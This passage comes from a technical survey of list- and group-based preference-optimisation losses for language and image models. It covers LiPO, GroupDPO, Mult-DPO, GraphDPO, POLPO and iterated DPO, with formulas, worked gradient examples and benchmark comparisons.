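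Two simpler losses in the LiPO paper also use the labels. One minimises the squared difference between each implicit score u and its label. This pushes training to make even poor answers more likely, but the scores cannot all be positive, because the average of exp(u/β) over answers from the reference policy always equals 1. The other loss turns the labels into shares that add up to one and fits the softmax of the implicit scores to them. For two answers labelled 0.9 and 0.1, this loss is lowest when the scores differ by log 9, or about 2.2, so training has a finite target.

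### Training on a smooth version of NDCG

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, replace the jumps in NDCG with a smooth approximation and maximise that. They later renamed the method Permutative Preference Alignment. It gives each answer a share of every rank instead of a single rank. For K answers, the share of rank i that goes to answer j is

P_ij = softmax over j of [ (K + 1 − 2i) · u_j − sum over m of |u_j − u_m| ] / τ.

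For implicit scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the shares of first place are 0.41, 0.34 and 0.25 at a temperature τ of 1, and 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01 at a temperature of 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the shares become an exact sort. A further step rescales the shares so that each answer's total across the ranks is also one. The loss is then

L = −(1/maxDCG) · sum over i of ( sum over j of P_ij · G_j ) / log₂(1 + i).

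A low temperature τ approximates the true NDCG closely but makes the gradients noisier, while a high one makes the ranks less distinct. Zhao and colleagues use τ = 1 after tuning.

They also test another approximation, ApproxNDCG, which estimates the rank of answer j as 1 plus the sum of σ( α(u_i − u_j) ) over the other answers i. With the scores above, the top answer gets an estimated rank of 1.88 when α = 1 and 1.01 when α = 25, the value they chose. At α = 25, two answers in the wrong order by a full point get almost no gradient, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. DPO would give the same pair a weight of 0.73.

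Both versions share NDCG's narrow range. Completely reversing the four answers in the table still gives an NDCG of 0.67, and reversing answers labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 gives 0.99. This keeps near-ties from distorting training, but the policy also learns very little from a list whose answers are all similar.

### Preferred and rejected sets

Sometimes the data only splits answers into a preferred set P and a rejected set N, with no order within each set. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) compares four losses for this case by differentiating each with respect to the implicit score of a preferred answer. The table gives these derivatives with the sign reversed, so a positive number means that training pushes the score up. P and N contain n_P and n_N answers, ū is the mean score of a set, and s_i is answer i's share of the sum of exp(u) over both sets.

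| Loss | Formula | Push on preferred answer i |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-margin | −log σ(ū_P − ū_N) | σ(ū_N − ū_P) / n_P |
| All-pairs | Average of −log σ(u_i − u_j) over every preferred–rejected pair | Sum over j in N of σ(u_j − u_i), divided by n_P · n_N |
| Softmax | Average over i in P of −log σ(u_i − M), where M = log( sum over N of exp u_j ) | σ(M − u_i) / n_P |
| Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO) | −log S, where S is the sum of s_i over P | s_i · (1/S − 1) |

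At the first update, the losses differ only in overall strength. They differ in other ways once answers in the same set have different scores. Suppose each set has one answer with a score of 1 and one with a score of −1. The next table gives the push on each of the four answers under these losses and two others, explained below. Only the comparison within each row matters.

| Loss | Preferred, score 1 | Preferred, score −1 | Rejected, score 1 | Rejected, score −1 |
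|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-margin | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| All-pairs | +0.15 | +0.35 | −0.35 | −0.15 |
| Softmax | +0.27 | +0.45 | −0.63 | −0.08 |
| MPO | +0.44 | +0.06 | −0.44 | −0.06 |
| Mult-DPO | +0.12 | +0.88 | −0.88 | −0.12 |
| Exact Plackett–Luce for sets | +0.38 | +0.87 | −1.11 | −0.15 |

The mean-margin loss pushes every answer in a set equally, so one extreme score can hide a ranking mistake. If both preferred answers score 0 and the rejected ones score 3 and −9, the margin is 3 and the loss is only 0.05, although one rejected answer scores higher than both preferred ones.

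The all-pairs objective corrects individual mistakes, pushing hardest on preferred answers that the model scores low and rejected answers that it scores high. Like any sum over pairs, it treats comparisons as independent even when they share an answer.

The softmax loss compares each preferred answer with all the rejected ones together, and most of the downward push falls on the highest-scoring rejected answer. This helps if that answer is bad, but does harm if it is a good answer that was rejected because of a labelling error.

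MPO, which Gupta and colleagues proposed in 2024, pushes the preferred answer that already scores 1 about seven times as hard as the other. S is the Plackett–Luce probability that someone's first choice comes from the preferred set, and a single preferred answer with a very high probability is enough to bring S close to 1. MPO can therefore give little weight to the rest of the set, which matters if the developer wants the policy to keep several good ways of answering.

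Like DPO, all four losses can let the probability of every listed answer fall. Leng and colleagues counter this with an extra term that trains the policy to reproduce the preferred answers.

*Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) starts from the condition that every preferred answer must rank above every rejected one, which is stricter than MPO's condition. The exact Plackett–Luce probability of this event is a sum over all orders of the preferred answers, or 3.6 million orders for ten preferred answers. A rearrangement reduces the sum to 2^k terms for k preferred answers, which is still too many for large sets.

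Mult-DPO replaces this sum with a simpler event. It imagines k independent draws from all the answers, with probabilities s_i, and asks how likely they are to produce each preferred answer exactly once. Dropping a constant, the loss is

L = k · log( sum over P and N of exp u_j ) − sum over P of u_i.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with the constant included, the approximate loss is never below the exact loss. The gap is at most (k − 1) · log(1 + A/B), where A and B are the sums of exp(u) over the preferred and rejected sets. With one preferred answer, the gap is zero. With more than one, the guarantee is tightest when the rejected answers still have high scores, and it weakens as training raises the preferred answers' scores relative to the rejected ones.

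The approximation can also push down a preferred answer. The push on preferred answer i is 1 − k · s_i, which turns negative once the answer's share s_i exceeds 1/k. With preferred scores of 3 and 1 and two rejected answers at 0, Mult-DPO's push on the highest-scoring answer is −0.62. Mult-DPO therefore equalises the preferred answers, although the data contains no evidence that they are equally good.

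This may suit recommendations, where a system should suggest several films or books, and Zhu and colleagues tested Mult-DPO only on such tasks. With a 3-billion-parameter model making recommendations in Reddit conversations, Mult-DPO beat the all-pairs loss, scoring 0.137 against 0.115 on NDCG over the top five suggestions. For books from Goodreads, the scores were 0.129 and 0.125, a difference close to the standard error. Mult-DPO can be extended to several ordered groups, such as films rated five stars, four stars, or fewer, by applying the same loss at each boundary between groups.

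### Ties and preference graphs

A tie can mean that two answers are equally good or that nobody knows which is better. DPO cannot represent either case, and developers commonly discard tied pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) keeps them by changing the preference model. One such model, from Rao and Kupper (1967), subtracts a threshold from the score difference before applying the logistic function. With a threshold of 1, two equally good answers each win 27% of the time and tie 46% of the time. Training on a tie then pulls the two scores together. In translation and summarisation experiments, adding ties made ordinary DPO worse but did not harm the variants designed for them.

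GraphDPO treats a tie as missing information instead. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, draw an arrow from each answer to every answer that ranks strictly below it and leave tied answers unconnected. Each answer i with at least one outgoing arrow has the loss

ℓ_i = −u_i + log( exp u_i + sum of exp u_j over the answers below i ),

and the total loss is the average of these terms. Tied answers never appear in each other's terms, so they exchange no gradient. In a graph made of ordered groups, the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of answers, because all members of a group share the same sum.

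In the paper's example, two of eight attempts at a programming problem pass all the tests, three pass 60% of them and three pass none. A Plackett–Luce loss would need an arbitrary order within each tied group. The table compares the pushes at the start of training, before GraphDPO's averaging.

| Tests passed | Plackett–Luce, arbitrary order within groups | GraphDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (two programs) | +0.88, +0.73 | +0.86 each |
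| 60% (three programs) | +0.57, +0.37, +0.12 | +0.46 each |
| 0% (three programs) | −0.22, −0.72, −1.72 | −1.04 each |

Plackett–Luce pushes one worthless program down almost eight times as hard as another for no reason. GraphDPO removes this arbitrary difference but still pushes down hardest on the answers with the most others ranked above them.

Liu and colleagues tested GraphDPO with 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models that wrote eight answers to each training prompt. The comparison includes GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rates each answer relative to the average of its group. Scores on the two maths tests are the percentage of correct answers, and scores on APPS, a programming benchmark, are the percentage of hidden tests passed.

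| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 85.6 | 84.0 | 68.7 |
| DPO on best and worst answer | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| PRO | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| MPO | 90.0 | 84.5 | 67.7 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |
| GraphDPO with a reference solution | 92.8 | 88.9 | 73.8 |

Answers in the maths experiments are either right or wrong, and with only two groups GraphDPO's loss is identical to the softmax loss for sets, so these results are not evidence for graphs as such. A comparison with two answers per prompt isolates the effect of ties more clearly. Both PRO and GraphDPO then use the DPO loss when one answer is right and the other wrong, but PRO also imposes an order on ties. GraphDPO scored 88.8% on GSM8K and PRO 86.7%, though each figure comes from a single training run.

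Only APPS gives graphs with three or more levels, and the untrained model's answers produced them for only 17.8% of a sample of its prompts. GraphDPO's gain over the untrained model was largest on the prompts with the most levels, but another training method might show the same pattern. Placing the reference solution above all the model's own attempts added 3.0 points on GSM8K with two answers per prompt, but only 0.3 with eight.

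Grouping programs by the share of tests they pass also creates comparisons that the test results do not strictly support. A program that passes tests 1 and 2 ranks above one that passes only test 3, even though each passes a test the other fails.

### Rankings from several checkers

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) avoids such comparisons with a rule called Pareto dominance. One answer ranks above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. Suppose program 1 passes tests 1 and 2, program 2 passes only test 3, and program 3 passes only test 1. Program 1 ranks above program 3, but program 2 can't be ranked against either.

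Their method, POLPO, maximises the total Plackett–Luce probability of all complete rankings that respect the known comparisons. In this example, three rankings qualify: 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 2-1-3. Their probabilities add up to exp u₁ / (exp u₁ + exp u₃). This sum doesn't depend on program 2, so the loss is the ordinary DPO loss for programs 1 and 3.

With more comparisons, POLPO fills the ranking from the top and adds up the probabilities of every permitted next choice. Let H(R) be the probability of ranking the remaining answers R without breaking a known comparison. Then H is 1 for an empty set, and otherwise

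H(R) = sum over permitted i of [ exp u_i / sum over j in R of exp u_j ] · H(R without i).

An answer is permitted if no remaining answer ranks above it. Storing H for each subset avoids listing the rankings, but the number of subsets can double with each added answer, from 256 for eight answers to 65,536 for sixteen. With eight answers, the calculation added less than 0.1% to training time. POLPO can therefore compute the exact loss that Mult-DPO approximates for small groups of answers.

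In a small experiment, training on a single score that combined the checks left one case almost entirely unsolved. The policy had to write a program that prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. There was one check for each number from 1 to 60, and only 33 is a multiple of both. After 153,600 sampled programs, GRPO rewarded by the share of checks passed was producing programs that passed 98% of checks on average but handled 33 correctly only 0.03% of the time, compared with 99% for POLPO. Failing on 33 lowers a program's reward by just one sixtieth of the maximum, so GRPO's reward did little to correct the error.

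The gains on ordinary tasks were smaller. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed every check. MBPP and APPS are programming tests, while IFM5 and MulDimIF contain prompts with several instructions about content or format.

| Method | MBPP | APPS | IFM5 | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reward only for passing everything | 41.5 | 23.6 | 56.4 | 88.3 |
| GRPO, reward for share passed | 42.5 | 23.3 | 57.1 | 89.1 |
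| DPO on all Pareto pairs | 39.7 | 21.7 | 61.0 | 89.0 |
| GraphDPO on the Pareto order | 41.3 | 21.8 | 59.6 | 89.7 |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 25.9 | 61.3 | 90.1 |

On code, POLPO beat every alternative, though the APPS figures come from one training run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On IFM5, plain DPO on the same pairs came within 0.3 points of POLPO, so most of the benefit there came from the comparisons rather than the more elaborate loss. GraphDPO scored below GRPO on both programming tests, although it had scored above GRPO on APPS in its own paper. The two papers used different models, benchmark versions and rules for ordering programs, so GraphDPO's advantage on code may depend on the set-up.

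POLPO gets no training signal from a group in which no answer dominates another. In theory, such groups should become common as the number of checks grows. If two answers each have an independent 50% chance of passing each check, one dominates the other 59% of the time with three checks but only 11% with ten. Real checks are strongly correlated, however, and Yamashita and colleagues found that groups with different outcomes but no dominance made up at most about 1% of the total.

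The same approach works when the checks measure different kinds of quality. In a test of 420 maths problems with format instructions, POLPO got both the answer and the format right in 33.8% of cases, compared with 31.9% for DPO on Pareto pairs and 30.7% for GRPO with the share-based reward. Its lead over DPO is only eight answers. Leaving the trade-off between the two goals unspecified does not guarantee progress on both, however. In a version without step-by-step thinking, POLPO followed instructions best but solved 26.9% of the maths problems, against 31.4% for GRPO with the all-or-nothing reward.

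Developers with graded ratings for qualities such as accuracy and tone can instead take a weighted sum of them and use any of the list losses. The weights determine how much better the tone must be to make up for lower accuracy. Pareto dominance needs no weights, but it works less well with finely graded ratings, because a tiny random difference on one scale can make two answers incomparable.

| Method | Input needed | How it weights answers or pairs | Main weakness |
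|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Ranked list | Equal push on every misordered pair | Ignores the size of errors |
| PRO | Complete ranking | Plackett–Luce, hardest on the worst answer | Needs an order even for ties |
| LiPO-λ | Scored list | Effect of a swap on DCG | Depends on the quality of the scores; neglects low ranks |
| Permutative Preference Alignment | Scored list | Gradient of a smoothed NDCG | Needs temperature tuning |
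| Mean-margin | Two sets | Equal within each set | Averages hide individual mistakes |
| All-pairs | Two sets | DPO weight for each pair | Treats overlapping pairs as independent |
| Softmax | Two sets | Hardest on the top-scoring rejected answer | Sensitive to good answers labelled as bad |
| MPO | Two sets | Favours preferred answers that already score well | Can neglect the rest of the preferred set |
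| Mult-DPO | Two or more ordered sets | Equalises answers within a preferred set | Can push the best answer down; tested only on recommendations |
| GraphDPO | Ordered groups with ties | Each answer against all those below it | Mixed results on code |
| POLPO | Several pass/fail checks | Joint probability of all known comparisons | No signal without dominance; cost can double with each added answer |

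## How much lists improve on pairs in experiments

Most papers that propose a list loss test it on their own models and data, so their reported gains are hard to compare. In the GroupDPO study of April 2026, Leng and colleagues tested five losses under the same conditions: ordinary DPO on a single pair, and the mean-margin, all-pairs, softmax and MPO losses on sets of answers.

### Sixteen answers against two

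Leng and colleagues collected answers from 16 open models to each prompt in a public dataset and scored them with a reward model. They put the eight highest-scoring answers in the preferred set and the eight lowest in the rejected set. For ordinary DPO, they drew one answer at random from each set. For the largest model, they used only eight answers per prompt to reduce computation.

The table gives the average score on 15 tests of maths, reasoning, coding and instruction following. The smallest model's average covers only 13 of them, because its scores on the two hardest maths tests were too low to be informative.

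| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| Imitating preferred answers only | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| DPO, random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best against worst answer | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Mean-margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| All-pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |

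In Leng and colleagues' experiments, every group loss beat the random pair on the two Olmo models, by 2.4 to 3.5 points at 7B and by 1.0 to 3.1 points at 32B. On Gemma, the softmax loss tied with the random pair and the other three group losses scored lower. The researchers conclude that groups consistently beat single pairs, but this is true only of the Olmo models.

The gains are also concentrated in maths. At 7B, the all-pairs loss beat the random pair by 5.7 points on the maths average and by 2.0 on the average of the other tests. At 32B, the group losses gained 4.9 to 7.0 points in maths, but outside maths only the all-pairs loss beat the random pair, by half a point.

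Training on only the best and worst answers captured more than half of the best group loss's gain on both Olmo models. At 32B it matched the softmax loss and beat the mean-margin loss. A developer still has to generate and score all the answers to find these two, but training on two takes much less compute than training on 16. This choice of pair did not help Gemma, which at β = 2 scored 31.7 with it and 31.8 with a random pair.

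The results for different group sizes on Olmo 3 7B show where the gains level off. With one answer on each side, all four group losses reduce to DPO, so the first column uses the DPO runs at the same β. These β values are much larger than the 0.1 in earlier examples because the study divides each log-probability by the length of the answer.

| Loss | 2 answers | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
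|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-margin, β = 15 | 43.3 | 45.4 | 49.8 | 51.2 |
| MPO, β = 5 | 46.5 | 49.4 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| All-pairs, β = 2 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Softmax, β = 2 | 48.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 50.9 |

Lists of eight answers give most of the improvement. Going from eight to 16 raised the score by 1.4 points with the mean-margin loss and by less with the all-pairs and MPO losses, while the softmax score fell. With 16 answers, the four losses score within 1.1 points of each other. Their order also changes from model to model, and the published scores have no error bars, so the study gives little reason to prefer one group loss to another.

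### Why averaging over pairs helps

For the all-pairs loss, part of the benefit has a simple statistical explanation. The gradient of single-pair DPO, g_pair, depends on which two answers the random draw picks. The all-pairs gradient, g_all, is the average of g_pair over every possible draw, so both have the same expected value μ. Leng and colleagues split the variance of the single-pair gradient into two parts:

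E‖g_pair − μ‖² = E‖g_all − μ‖² + E‖g_pair − g_all‖².

The last term is the noise from choosing one pair. It is never negative, so the all-pairs gradient cannot be noisier than the single-pair gradient.

In the earlier example of two preferred and two rejected answers, with scores of 1 and −1 in each set, a random pair leaves out the lower-scoring preferred answer half the time. Otherwise, that answer gets a push of 0.50 or 0.88, depending on which rejected answer it is paired with. The all-pairs loss gives it the average over all draws, 0.35, at every step. In the training runs, all-pairs gradients were also smaller and steadier than those of random-pair DPO.

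Less noise does not change which policy minimises the loss, so single-pair training might partly catch up with larger batches or more steps. Leng and colleagues gave every method the same 1,139 steps. A run with 16 answers per prompt therefore processed eight times as many answers as a run with two, and the study does not show which method would perform better with equal computation.

### When preferred answers become less likely

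As noted earlier, the DPO loss can fall while both answers become less likely. A single gradient step shows how this happens. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. A small DPO step moves the model's parameters in the direction g_w − g_l, which changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

preferred: ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l,  rejected: g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖².

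The preferred answer loses probability whenever g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². This can happen when the rejected answer has the larger gradient and the two answers share a lot of text, which makes their gradients point in similar directions. If g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, the preferred answer changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one by 1.2 − 4 = −2.8. The gap grows by 2.6, so the loss falls even though the model is now less likely to produce the preferred answer.

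The usual remedy is to add a likelihood term, which trains the model to reproduce the preferred answers as supervised fine-tuning does. With a weight of α, the term for one preferred answer is

−α · log π(y_w|x) / (length of y_w).

The likelihood term's gradient always pushes up the probability of the preferred answer. The DPO part of the gradient is scaled down as the margin grows, but the likelihood part is not, so it can stop a decline in that probability that would otherwise continue. Leng and colleagues used α = 1 for all the results above.

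The next table shows results for Olmo 3 7B trained without the term, with β = 2 throughout. The early checkpoint is the one with the best maths score, reached after 200 to 300 steps with the group losses and 1,100 steps with DPO.

| Loss | Without the term, best maths checkpoint | Without the term, end of training | With the term, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 45.8 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
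| Mean-margin | 42.2 | 2.1 | 47.8 |
| All-pairs | 45.7 | 11.3 | 52.0 |
| Softmax | 46.1 | 8.8 | 50.0 |
| MPO | 42.7 | 4.5 | 51.2 |

Without the likelihood term, all four group losses ruined the model by the end of training, while single-pair DPO lost less than three points. Even at their best checkpoints, the group losses had almost no advantage over single-pair DPO. Preferred answers became much less likely relative to the reference policy in all four group runs, and adding the likelihood term largely prevented this. A larger β might also have limited the damage, but every run on fixed data without the term used β = 2.

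Some of the gain that the study attributes to comparing more answers may come from imitating more of them, because the likelihood term trains the model to imitate eight good answers per prompt in group training and only one in single-pair training. Imitation cannot explain the whole gain, since the model trained only to imitate preferred answers scored 42.7.

Leng and colleagues also tested the losses online. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote eight answers to each maths problem during training, and a program sorted them into right and wrong. The table gives average scores on six maths tests.

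| Loss | Without the likelihood term | With the likelihood term |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| All-pairs | 45.9 | 46.6 |
| Mean-margin | 46.6 | 47.6 |
| MPO | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Softmax | 44.1 | 47.3 |

With the term, groups beat the random pair by 0.9 to 1.9 points, less than the 4.6 to 6.1 points they gained in maths on Olmo 3 7B with fixed data. The effect of the term also looks smaller here, but these scores come from each run's best checkpoint, and several runs without the term collapsed later.

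### Fitting a group into memory

Group losses can take a lot of memory to compute because the update for each answer depends on the scores of the others. A straightforward program runs the model on all 16 answers, computes the loss and then works backwards through the calculation. Until it finishes, it must store the intermediate results, called activations, for every answer. In the main experiments, this needed more memory than an 80-gigabyte graphics processor has.

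A developer can instead compute the all-pairs loss one pair at a time, which keeps memory use low but repeats a lot of work. Eight preferred and eight rejected answers make 64 pairs, so the model processes 128 answers, with each of the 16 originals processed eight times.

Leng and colleagues avoid both problems with two passes over the group. The first pass computes the implicit scores u_i without storing activations. From these scores, the program works out how sensitive the loss is to each answer:

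c_i = ∂L/∂u_i.

The second pass treats these coefficients as constants and minimises the sum of c_i · u_i, one answer at a time. By the chain rule, this sum has the same gradient as the original loss at the current parameters. In the earlier example with scores of 1 and −1 on each side, the all-pairs coefficients are −0.15 and −0.35 for the preferred answers and +0.35 and +0.15 for the rejected ones. With these four numbers, the program can process each answer without keeping the others in memory.

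The memory needed for activations then hardly depends on the size of the group, but every step needs an extra forward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward one, so this adds about a third to the total. Only the first derivatives match, which is enough for common optimisers such as AdamW but not for methods that use second derivatives. The model also still has to process every answer, which is why the 32B experiments stopped at eight answers per group.

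### Tests of full rankings

GroupDPO discards the order within each set, so its results cannot show whether training on a full ranking helps. The main experiments on that question are older and use weaker models.

Liu and colleagues tested LiPO in 2024 on T5 models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters. An 11-billion-parameter reward model compared the eight answers to each prompt. The DPO baseline trained on every pair from the list, so it used the same answers and order as the Plackett–Luce loss. The table shows how often a PaLM 2 judge preferred each model's answer to a reference answer.

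| Task and policy size | DPO on all pairs | Plackett–Luce | LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 770M | 67.1 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| Helpful dialogue, 770M | 44.8 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Reddit summaries, 11B | 82.4 | 82.0 | 83.8 |
| Helpful dialogue, 11B | 68.8 | 68.8 | 69.8 |

The Plackett–Luce loss never clearly beat DPO on pairs. LiPO-λ, which also uses the size of the quality differences, scored 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than DPO. The 95% confidence intervals are about one point either way, so the smaller gains are uncertain. Human raters favoured LiPO-λ more strongly. When they picked the best of three summaries, they chose LiPO-λ 40% of the time, DPO 19% and Plackett–Luce 16%. For dialogue, they chose LiPO-λ 27% of the time and the other two 20% each.

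Most of the losses did better with more than two answers per prompt, but only LiPO-λ kept improving as the list grew. This may be because longer lists contain more near-ties, which count for little in LiPO-λ but count as full comparisons in the other losses.

Liu and colleagues also trained on human rankings, using prompts from the OpenAssistant dataset that had exactly three ranked answers. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons, DPO 25.5% and Plackett–Luce 23.5%. The test set had only 155 prompts, so the gap between LiPO-λ and DPO is two or three answers.

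Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, compared more ways of using the same list. Each prompt had eight answers scored by a reward model. The next table shows the average of four win rates against the starting model, two from reward models and two from GPT-4 Turbo. The Mistral 7B figures come from the paper's 2024 version.

| Training | Information from the list | Qwen2 0.5B | Mistral 7B |
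|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | Two answers | 57.1 | 67.4 |
| DPO, best against each of the others | Eight answers, only the best one identified | 58.1 | 79.2 |
| DPO, all pairs | Eight answers, full order | 58.7 | 78.3 |
| Plackett–Luce | Eight answers, full order | 58.2 | 79.4 |
| LiPO-λ | Eight answers, order and scores | 58.8 | 80.7 |
| Permutative Preference Alignment | Eight answers, order and scores | 60.2 | 80.9 |

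The new method did best on both models, though it barely beat LiPO-λ on Mistral. On Llama 3.1 8B, which the 2025 version added, its AlpacaEval win rate was 61.3%, compared with 60.4% for LiPO-λ, 59.8% for Plackett–Luce and 59.6% for DPO on all pairs.

One of the two reward models that judged the results had also labelled the training data, so some of these gains may reflect that model's preferences. In a small human study, twenty raters judged 300 pairs of answers across three comparisons and preferred the new method to DPO 55% of the time and to LiPO 54% of the time. With about 100 pairs in each comparison, both results are compatible with no difference.

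### Ranked lists for image models

The Plackett–Luce loss has done better in work on image generators. Diffusion models make an image by removing noise in many small steps, and developers have adapted DPO to train them on people's preferences between images. *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) introduces Diffusion-LPO, which combines users' feedback on images for the same caption into a ranked list and applies the Plackett–Luce version of DPO to it. Diffusion-LPO beat pairwise DPO on visual quality and agreement with preferences in text-to-image generation, image editing and adaptation to individual users.

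This result may not hold for text. Combining feedback from different users can rank images that no user compared directly, so the ranking may add information that the original pairs lack. Training a pairwise baseline on every pair in the combined list would show whether the listwise loss itself helps.

Two related methods use a reward model, rather than people, to rank images. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* introduces RankDPO, which improved two Stable Diffusion models' image quality and how well they followed prompts. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) trains directly on the reward scores of a group of images, so, like LiPO, it uses how far apart the candidates' scores are as well as their order.

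### Better order or just more answers

Zhao and colleagues' experiments on text come closest to separating the two explanations. Going from two answers to eight, by comparing the best answer with each of the other seven, raised the average by 1.0 points on Qwen2 and 11.8 on Mistral. This method ignores the order of the other seven. Adding that order, by training on all pairs, raised the average by a further 0.6 points on Qwen2 but lowered it by 1.0 on Mistral. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the number of answers matters more than the number of comparisons between them.

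The gain on Mistral is much larger than any in the GroupDPO study, where groups beat the best-against-worst pair by at most 1.5 points. The studies used different measures, and style or length can raise a win rate against the starting model but not a maths score. GroupDPO's single-pair baseline also included the likelihood term, which the DPO losses that Zhao and colleagues compared did not. A developer who already trains on well-chosen pairs with that term should expect a gain closer to GroupDPO's.

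Ranking answers more accurately doesn't necessarily make a model write better ones. When Zhao and colleagues made their smooth approximation closer to the true NDCG, the trained model's win rate tended to fall. They suggest that the closer approximation made good answers with similar labels less likely. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the Plackett–Luce loss reproduced clean rankings better than DPO on pairs, but giving it four candidates instead of two did not improve the model's answers.

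For text, most of the gain seems to come from having more answers per prompt. Using the size of the quality differences may add another one to three points, while using only the order has shown no reliable benefit. This conclusion rests mostly on models from 2024 or earlier. None of these studies includes the cleanest test, which would compare training a recent model on a full ranking with training it on the same answers split into two unordered sets, using equal computation.

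The effort of labelling a list also depends on who does it. A reward model can score 16 answers quickly, so training on all of them makes sense if there is enough computing power. When people provide the labels, ranking a long list may not be the best use of their time. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, propose generating many answers but asking people to compare only the most informative pairs. Their method estimates how much each comparison would reduce the errors that matter most for the final policy, and chooses the pairs before anyone has labelled them. In DPO experiments on film reviews and dialogue, it made better use of a fixed number of labels than common ways of choosing pairs.

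## Training in rounds on the model's own answers

Longer rankings give a policy more information about answers already collected. But training changes which answers the policy produces, so comparisons between the old answers become less relevant. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset contains only the judgement that A is better than B. The table shows two policies that DPO could reach with β = 0.1.

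| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| First possible result | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Second possible result | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Both policies have the same loss because A is six times as likely as B in each. If C is a bad answer, the second policy is much worse. Two new samples from it would include C 88% of the time, so labellers would quickly find the problem.

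### The basic loop

Iterated DPO replaces the fixed dataset with a cycle:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. An annotator scores or compares them.
3. A program builds preference pairs from the results, often the highest-scoring answer against the lowest.
4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the cycle starts again with the new policy.

In what *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls online DPO, the cycle repeats at every training step. Other developers collect thousands of pairs before each round of training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts answers from a recent checkpoint as on-policy, and mentions a less demanding compromise: generating one batch in advance and mixing it with older data. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments, refreshing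 the answers every few updates worked about as well as refreshing them at every update.

Unlike DPO on a fixed dataset, the loop needs someone or something to label new answers throughout training.

### Who labels the answers

People are usually too slow and expensive to label every round, and a reward model is much cheaper. For example, *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) uses one to label new pairs of answers in three rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter maths model. Using a reward model brings back the first stage of RLHF and its main weakness, which is that a reward model trained on old answers may misjudge new ones.

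A general-purpose language model can also label the answers. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024. At each training step the policy writes two answers, another language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on the result with the DPO loss or a similar one. If the labelling model is stronger than the policy, part of any improvement comes from the stronger model's knowledge.

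### Whether to reset the reference policy

Guo and colleagues keep the same reference policy throughout, while Tsai and colleagues replace it each round with the latest model. The choice determines how far the policy can move. Let η be the coefficient of the KL penalty when the reference is the previous round's model, π_t. The formula for the optimal policy then gives

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/η ),

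where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one". If the reward stays the same, T rounds give

π_T(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp( T · r(x,y)/η ).

This is the policy that one round would reach with a penalty of η/T. In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, setting η = 1 gives the best answer a probability of 0.53 after one round, 0.80 after two and 0.93 after three. With a fixed reference and β = 1, the optimum stays at 0.53, and extra rounds only help the policy get closer to it.

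Resetting therefore allows both larger improvements and larger mistakes. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that noisy preferences in one round distort the reference for the next, so errors can build up. In the formula above, the exponent accumulates each round's labelling errors along with the true reward. Unrelated errors partly cancel, but a bias that recurs every round, such as a preference for long answers, moves the policy further each time.

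Restarting each round from the initial model can prevent this build-up. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tracked personality traits over rounds of DPO on a small Qwen3 model. Neither of the two traits tested, "lucky" and "misanthropy", grew stronger when every round started from the initial model and used it as the reference.

### Which pairs to train on

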